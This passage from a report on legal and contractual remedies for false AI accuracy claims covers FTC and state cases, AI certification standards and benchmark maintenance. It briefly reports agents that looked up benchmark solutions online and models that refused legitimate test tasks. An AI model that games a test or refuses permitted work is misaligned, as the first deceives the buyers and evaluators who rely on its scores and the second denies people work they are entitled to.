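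The reduced access should be fairly easy to prove, because users can count the searches they were allowed. The switch to weaker models is harder to prove, since only Perplexity's records show which model answered each query. The case may not reach the proof stage as a class action, because Perplexity's terms require individual arbitration, according to ConductAtlas. The Claude Max judge also rejected a claim that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. That ruling doesn't decide the Perplexity case, but it suggests that customers need a clear promise that the service will stay the same.

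Regulators have brought the best-known cases about false accuracy figures. Workado advertised its text detector as over 98% accurate, but the detector was only about 53% accurate on non-academic text, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). Workado had not built the underlying model or tested it on the marketing text that customers typically submitted, according to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*.

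Workado had to keep evidence for its claims and email eligible customers about the settlement, but the FTC announced no refunds. A customer who wanted money would have had to bring a separate claim and prove that the 98% figure was part of the contract, that it was false for the customer's own kind of text, and that this caused a loss.

The commission can act against an accuracy claim that lacked good evidence when the company made it, without proving the true rate. By contrast, a buyer with a warranty has to prove that the system fell short. If the buyer proves this, the supplier owes the refund, however careful it was and however strong its evidence for the 2% promise.

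The Texas attorney general called Pieces Technologies' hallucination rates "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive, but reports of the settlement include no competing measurement. The company claimed a rate of under one "severe" hallucination per 100,000 summaries. Confirming that with 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding none, which would cost $12 million at $40 per summary. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so even the claimed rate would allow up to 54 severe hallucinations.

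The settlement involved no payment. Pieces can have an auditor substantiate its metrics instead of explaining them in its marketing, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that the attorney general can cancel it after one year on request. The state acted under its consumer protection law, so the settlement did not decide whether any hospital had a warranty or had lost money.

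| Case | Claimed | Measured or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workado | Over 98% accuracy | About 53% on non-academic text | Federal order, 2025 |
| Pieces | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | No competing figure reported | Texas settlement, 2024 |
| Claude Max | 5 or 20 times Pro's usage | 3.5 or 6 times per week, as alleged | Some claims continue |
| Dobin and Tesla | Full Self-Driving | Not available to the customer | About $10,600 repaid |

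### False statements about safety and to investors

California and New York also penalise some false statements by developers of the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misstating whether they follow their published safety framework. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a statement made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances is not a violation.

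New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Crowell & Moring, the state's attorney general announced a new unit in November 2026 to lead its enforcement.

Neither law would help the claims buyer recover its fees, because the state brings the case and both laws concern catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons. The state could seek a penalty for a false red-team result about such risks, but not for a false error rate on insurance claims.

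Investors have separate claims under securities law. They generally have to prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. US authorities can also bring charges. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised over $40 million. They alleged that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases automatically, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors did the work by hand.

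Such cases compensate investors or punish the company, but they don't compensate its customers. They can help a customer's own claim, though, because prosecutors may uncover internal test results that the customer could not have obtained alone.

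## The pressure towards standard test protocols

Suppose the supplier of the claims assistant has fifty customers, and each has negotiated its own version of the 2% clause. One counts a refusal to answer as an error, another allows two retries after a timeout, and a third excludes handwritten files. Marking each test costs $20,000, so the fifty tests cost $1 million a year. Everyone involved has some reason to prefer a common test protocol, which specifies the whole test from its tasks to its scoring.

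### Who gains from a common test

A common protocol makes contracts cheaper to draft, because the parties can refer to one document instead of inventing their own rules. It should also prevent some disputes. In the dispute over the June test, 12 of the 20 errors involved illegible scans, a change in the law or server timeouts. An industry-wide protocol could have set rules for all three before anyone signed.

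Buyers could also compare bids more easily. Suppose one bidder for the flood agency's contract reports an error rate of 1.4% and another reports 1.9%. If the first tested its product on windscreen claims and the second on disputed liability claims, the second may have the better product. With a common protocol, the agency could use the published results to decide which products to test on its own files.

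Trout and colleagues argue that a recognised standard gives insurers comparable information about each applicant, so they can sort applications faster. It would also help insurers learn from losses. An insurer can't tell whether customers with a 1% error rate make fewer claims than customers with a 3% rate if each customer defines an error differently.

Trout and colleagues add that a common standard makes court decisions more predictable. American negligence cases often depend on whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. If a $20,000 test would cut the chance of a $500,000 loss by ten percentage points, it would prevent $50,000 in losses on average, so a company that skipped it would look careless. A widely used protocol helps a court decide which tests a careful company would have run.

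However, with a shared test, one unlucky result affects every customer. If all fifty customers rely on one 500-file test, an assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% has a 14% chance of failing for all of them, whereas it would fail about seven of fifty separate tests. The customers could solve this by paying for a larger shared test. With 5,000 files and a limit of 100 errors, an assistant with an error rate of 1.5% would fail less than 1% of the time, and one with an error rate of 3% would pass less than 1% of the time. The marking would cost $200,000, a fifth of the price of the separate tests, but the files would no longer represent any one customer's work.

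### The precedent of Underwriters Laboratories

Insurers have backed a common testing system before. In 1894, when electrical equipment was a new fire hazard, American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL). It wrote safety standards, tested products and let those that passed carry its mark. According to Trout and colleagues, the mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers looked for it too.

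Electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico came to require that certain products be listed by an approved certifier such as UL, though no general law required its mark. The National Fire Protection Association, which insurers had also formed, drafted the American code, and public authorities then gave it legal force.

The arc-fault circuit interrupter, which cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, shows how long this could take. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and introduced a standard in late 1996. The American electrical code required the devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. The interrupters probably explain only part of that fall, since many older homes still lack them.

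The insurers' incentives carry over well to AI, because an insurer that pays for failures benefits from preventing them. The products are less alike, because the claims supplier can change every customer's assistant overnight. A toaster stays much the same after it leaves the factory, and UL can inspect the factory to confirm that new toasters match the one it tested.

The insurance start-up AIUC suggested a partial solution in its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026. The response lists changes that should lead to a new assessment, including a new model version, prompt, data source, tool or host, or a different customer population. AIUC would usually reassess only the parts that a change could affect. Software could compare the claims assistant's live configuration with Schedule A every day, which is cheaper than inspecting a factory.

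The speed of the technology is harder to deal with. The interrupters took about three years to get from a UL standard into the code. If the tasks AI agents can complete kept doubling in length every four months, they would be about 500 times longer after three years. UL could also approve a toaster without knowing whose kitchen it would go into, but an AI assistant that handles windscreen claims well may be poor at flood claims.

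### Whether certification requires a score

A certificate may mean that a company has a testing procedure, or that its product reached a required score. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks on this point, including AIUC-1, which belongs to the lead author's employer. They disclose this, and say the co-authors from other organisations checked the comparison but take no position on AIUC-1's relative merits.

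**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must define and document how it verifies and validates its systems, but it chooses the measures and the acceptable results. The standard doesn't mention hallucinations. In principle, the claims supplier could set itself a 10% error limit, follow its procedures and obtain a certificate.

**The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use, and its supplement on generative AI covers hallucinations. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, and NIST doesn't certify that organisations comply with it.

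**STAR for AI** is a certification programme from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its controls require companies to validate a system's outputs but don't prescribe how to prevent hallucinations. The alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* require independent assessments at least once a year. Auditors obtain existing reports, check whether these covered AI risks, and look for records of red-teaming or security tests, all of which they can do without learning the system's error rate.

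**AIUC-1** comes closest to requiring a score. Trout and colleagues describe it as the only one of the four that requires products to reach set benchmarks, which are tested quarterly. But the requirements AIUC attached to its consultation response contain no numerical pass mark. They require outside experts to test for hallucinations, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools at least every three months.

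AIUC keeps the list of required evidence separately. According to a copy on myctrl.tools' page *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, one item requires a report on the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of repairs, again without a pass mark. AIUC conducts the technical tests and reviews the results before it issues a certificate, so it may apply limits that don't appear in these documents. A buyer should ask for the product's score and any limit AIUC applied.

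The AIUC-1 text gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change that needs formal approval. If performance is measured by accuracy, the claims assistant could fall from 98.5% to 90% without reaching that level, even though its error rate would have risen from 1.5% to 10%.

| | What it covers | Testing | Published pass mark | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI | Required, on the company's own terms | None | Probably every five years |
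| NIST framework | Management of AI risk, with no certificate | Recommended | None | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Mainly security controls | Required | None | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | A particular AI agent and its controls | By outsiders, every three months | None in the requirements | Every quarter |

Like a SOC 2 report, these certificates can support the 2% clause but can't replace it.

### Who checks the auditors

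Certifiers assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body assesses the certifiers. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for certifiers. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) shows how India's accreditation board applies it. The certifier identifies the document that meets each requirement, and the board's assessors review the answers. Accreditation gives buyers some assurance that a certifier is competent and independent, but it can't add a performance score that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require.

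AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, AIUC-1. The first was Schellman, which was also the first certifier that the American accreditation body ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI, a British certifier, also audits companies' controls for AIUC-1. A buyer may therefore recognise the auditor for either certificate, although different organisations supervise the audits.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that suppliers can buy once certified. The supplier also chooses its auditor and which of its AI agents to have certified. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

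AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. This gives AIUC a real incentive to test honestly, but a weaker one when a customer buys the certificate without the insurance. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data an audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test. The buyer of the claims assistant should do both, because it would learn very little from a certificate for the supplier's customer-service chatbot.

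### Work at NIST, in Europe and at MLCommons

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that suits the test's purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary and sets no required score. A contract could still use it as a reporting checklist, so that a supplier that quotes a result of 1.4% must also state the prompts and settings used and the uncertainty in the result.

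European standards could have more legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to that standard. But Europe's standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation in October 2025. The next month, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. Even with a finished standard on quality management, a buyer would still have to set its own error limit.

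MLCommons, an industry consortium known for computer benchmarks, already offers a common safety test called AILuminate, whose first full version appeared in December 2024. The test sends chatbots prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and gives each system one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". MLCommons keeps the official test prompts hidden.

Most of the grades depend on how a system compares with reference models, so an unchanged system could drop a grade if MLCommons later chose safer ones. A buyer that wants a contract to require at least "Good" should therefore name the version of the test. AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives dangerous responses, so its grades don't show whether the chatbot reads insurance policies correctly.

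### How Terminal-Bench sets and repairs its rules

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, shows how much work a common test needs. Each task has written instructions, a computer environment, a reference solution, an automatic grader, and limits on time and computing resources. Before version 2.0 was released, people and AI models reviewed it and testers tried to exploit it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found that 28 of that version's 89 tasks needed repair.

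In 57% of the faulty tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed. One grader rejected any answer that changed a database file by even one byte, though the instructions didn't forbid this. In 43%, something outside the test had changed after release, such as a software package or website. In 29%, the environment was at fault, often because resource limits were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

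After the repairs, the success rate on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, largely because the old graders had been rejecting valid answers. A supplier could have breached a contract even though its system answered those tasks correctly. None of the 19 systems tested moved more than three places in the ranking, so the faulty version was still fairly useful for comparing products.

Time limits can matter as much as the tasks. More than half the failed attempts on the repaired version ran out of time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in one harness than in another under the standard limit, but most of the gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. A promise of "70% on Terminal-Bench" therefore means little unless it specifies a time limit.

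For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processor capacity, then chose limits that no longer affected the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight. Of the eight removed, two were too easy, two caused models to refuse, two had public solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers counted a task as too easy, or "saturated", if every model in the latest generation solved it five times out of five.

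These choices make sense for comparing models, but a contract may need different ones. An eight-hour limit prevents slow computers from distorting the scores, but a claims handler may need an answer within two minutes. Removing easy tasks also makes the test less like the buyer's ordinary work, which includes many simple claims.

Removing easy tasks can also lower the score of an unchanged system. A system that solves 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%. If the maintainers remove ten tasks that every system solves, this system's score falls to 50 out of 90, or about 56%. A supplier that promised at least 60% would then be in breach.

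### The costs of using the same test

Suppliers can train models for a fixed public test, and a model may find the answers without their help. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes agents that found solutions on the internet. The maintainers now score such attempts as zero and require a full record of every successful attempt.

Hidden tasks reduce this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index of programming tests with three parts, one of which consists of 132 unpublished tasks. But secrecy makes faults harder to find. Within months of Terminal-Bench 2.0's release, its public issue trackers held over 50 open reports of defective tasks. If only the test's owner can see the tasks, a supplier may not be able to prove that the grader rejected a correct answer. A contract that uses hidden tasks should let an independent expert inspect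 them after a failure.

Tests can also become outdated quickly. Snorkel AI reported that the best system on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had reached 87.4% by September 2026, and has since archived that leaderboard. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its index between May and November 2026. Frequent revision keeps a test useful for comparing the newest models but makes scores from different months harder to compare. Trout and colleagues also warn that a legislature could write a premature or easily gamed standard into law, where it would be difficult to change.

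Companies that help write a standard also have an advantage, since they can favour methods they already use. Large suppliers can spread the cost of complying over more customers. If a standard required a $20,000 test every quarter, the cost would be 13% of revenue for a supplier with one customer paying $600,000 a year, but under 0.3% for a supplier with fifty such customers. AIUC asked the Financial Stability Board to let companies use equivalent methods, even though it would profit from a rule that favoured its own methods. Buyers could similarly accept any qualified tester that follows the agreed method.

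The most serious drawback of a standard protocol is that many buyers can miss the same flaw. Suppose the assistant misreads a rare flood exclusion, and each of ten buyers has a 50% chance of finding the problem with its own independent test. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they all rely on one shared test with the same 50% chance of finding it, the chance that all ten miss it rises to 50%. AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few testing methods or providers can create "correlated false confidence".

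Shared test software can have the same effect. When Buchanan and colleagues examined 34 tasks from another collection of benchmarks, human reviewers found two bugs that the automated audit had missed. The bugs were in shared grading code and affected 13 of the tasks. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed had explicitly documented blind spots, so buyers often can't tell what else they need to test.

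The best response is probably to standardise the method and leave the tasks to the buyer. For claims assistants, a common method could specify how to draw files at random, how to handle timeouts, how many times to run each file, and how two experts should mark the answers. The buyer would supply its own files, define a wrong answer and set the limit. AIUC-1 already goes some way towards this by requiring quarterly outside tests of risks that the customer defines.

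A common method should also require separate results for each type of case, so that buyers can adjust them to their own work. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment for safety tests:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of such requests in real use

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate, roughly a twofold difference. Hateful requests were also more common in a sample of real conversations, so the estimated frequency of failures was about seven times higher for hate (7 per 100,000 requests) than for self-harm (1 per 100,000). The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to recognise as the test prompts, which may not be true.

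Letting buyers choose the tasks also has a drawback, because results from different buyers are then not directly comparable. The claims buyer could use its own 500 files for the binding test and add 200 files shared across the industry. At $40 an answer, the shared files would cost another $8,000. Results on them would help insurers and other buyers compare products, while the refund would still depend on the buyer's own claims.

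### When a named standard changes during a contract

If a contract names a particular version of a standard, a court will normally apply that version even after its publisher has replaced it. If the contract refers to the standard "as amended from time to time", later versions usually apply automatically. If it gives only the standard's name, both sides may have a reasonable argument. The supplier can say it set its price for the version that existed when the contract was signed, and the buyer can say it wanted protection that kept up with the technology.

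Automatic updates are risky when one party controls the standard. AIUC revises its standard every quarter and also sells insurance, so a customer that promises to comply with every new version gives its insurer considerable power over the terms of the policy.

Even a minor reorganisation of a standard can cause confusion. In early 2026 AIUC retired requirement E007, on approving changes to a system, and merged it into E004. A supplier that had promised to "comply with E007" could argue that the duty no longer exists, and the buyer could reply that it is now part of E004. A contract that describes the duty in words as well as by number avoids this dispute.

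Naming a fixed version of a test is usually safer, but an old test can stop working. Outside changes caused faults in twelve Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, and the provider of an automated grader may retire the model behind it. The parties should therefore store the test software and agree on a replacement in advance. Lenders learned the need for a replacement when the publisher of LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world, wound it down. Many American contracts had no workable substitute, so Congress passed a law in 2022 to supply one. Parties that rely on a discontinued AI benchmark shouldn't expect similar help.

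The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now use version numbers that could help contract drafters. Each part of the number tells users what to do with earlier results:

| Part that changes | Example | Terminal-Bench's rule | Possible contract rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks or time limits | Run the test again | Keep the old version until renewal |
| Second | A corrected grader | Grade the saved answers again | Apply the correction to recent tests |
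| Third | Updated documentation | Keep the results | No effect |

A grader may be corrected after the parties have acted on its results, which makes it hard to decide whether to reopen them. Suppose the assistant fails in June and the supplier refunds $600,000. In September the test's publisher discovers that the grader rejected valid answers. The supplier will want its money back, but the buyer may already have paid for a replacement. A deadline for reopening results, such as sixty days after the test, would let the parties correct recent mistakes without leaving every refund open to dispute for years.

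Artificial Analysis faced a milder form of this problem when it adopted version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, which has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but corrected graders. It regraded the saved answers, but kept the old result if the new grader couldn't process an answer or if the result changed only because the grader's verdicts varied between runs. A contract could adopt the same rule, which would stop either side from regrading until it got the result it wanted.

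Converting an old threshold into a new one is less reliable. For the 19 systems that Buchanan and colleagues tested, the average relationship between the two versions was

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

Based on the average relationship between the two versions, a promise of 70% on the old version would become about 75% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, scored over seven points higher than that relationship predicts. With a threshold converted this way, its score could fall by seven points and still match the prediction, so the buyer would have less protection than before. It would be better to run the supplier's own system on both versions before changing the threshold, and to repeat each test enough times that chance has little effect on the new figure.

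The 2% clause is less exposed to these changes because its files come from the buyer, but it could still refer to a common method for drawing and marking them. Wording such as this would cover most revisions:

> The tester will follow version 2.3 of the industry test method. A later version applies only from the next renewal, unless both parties agree otherwise in writing. If the publisher corrects a marking rule within sixty days of a test, the tester will mark the stored answers again. If nobody can carry out version 2.3, an expert chosen by both parties will select the closest available method and adjust it to keep the promise equally strict.
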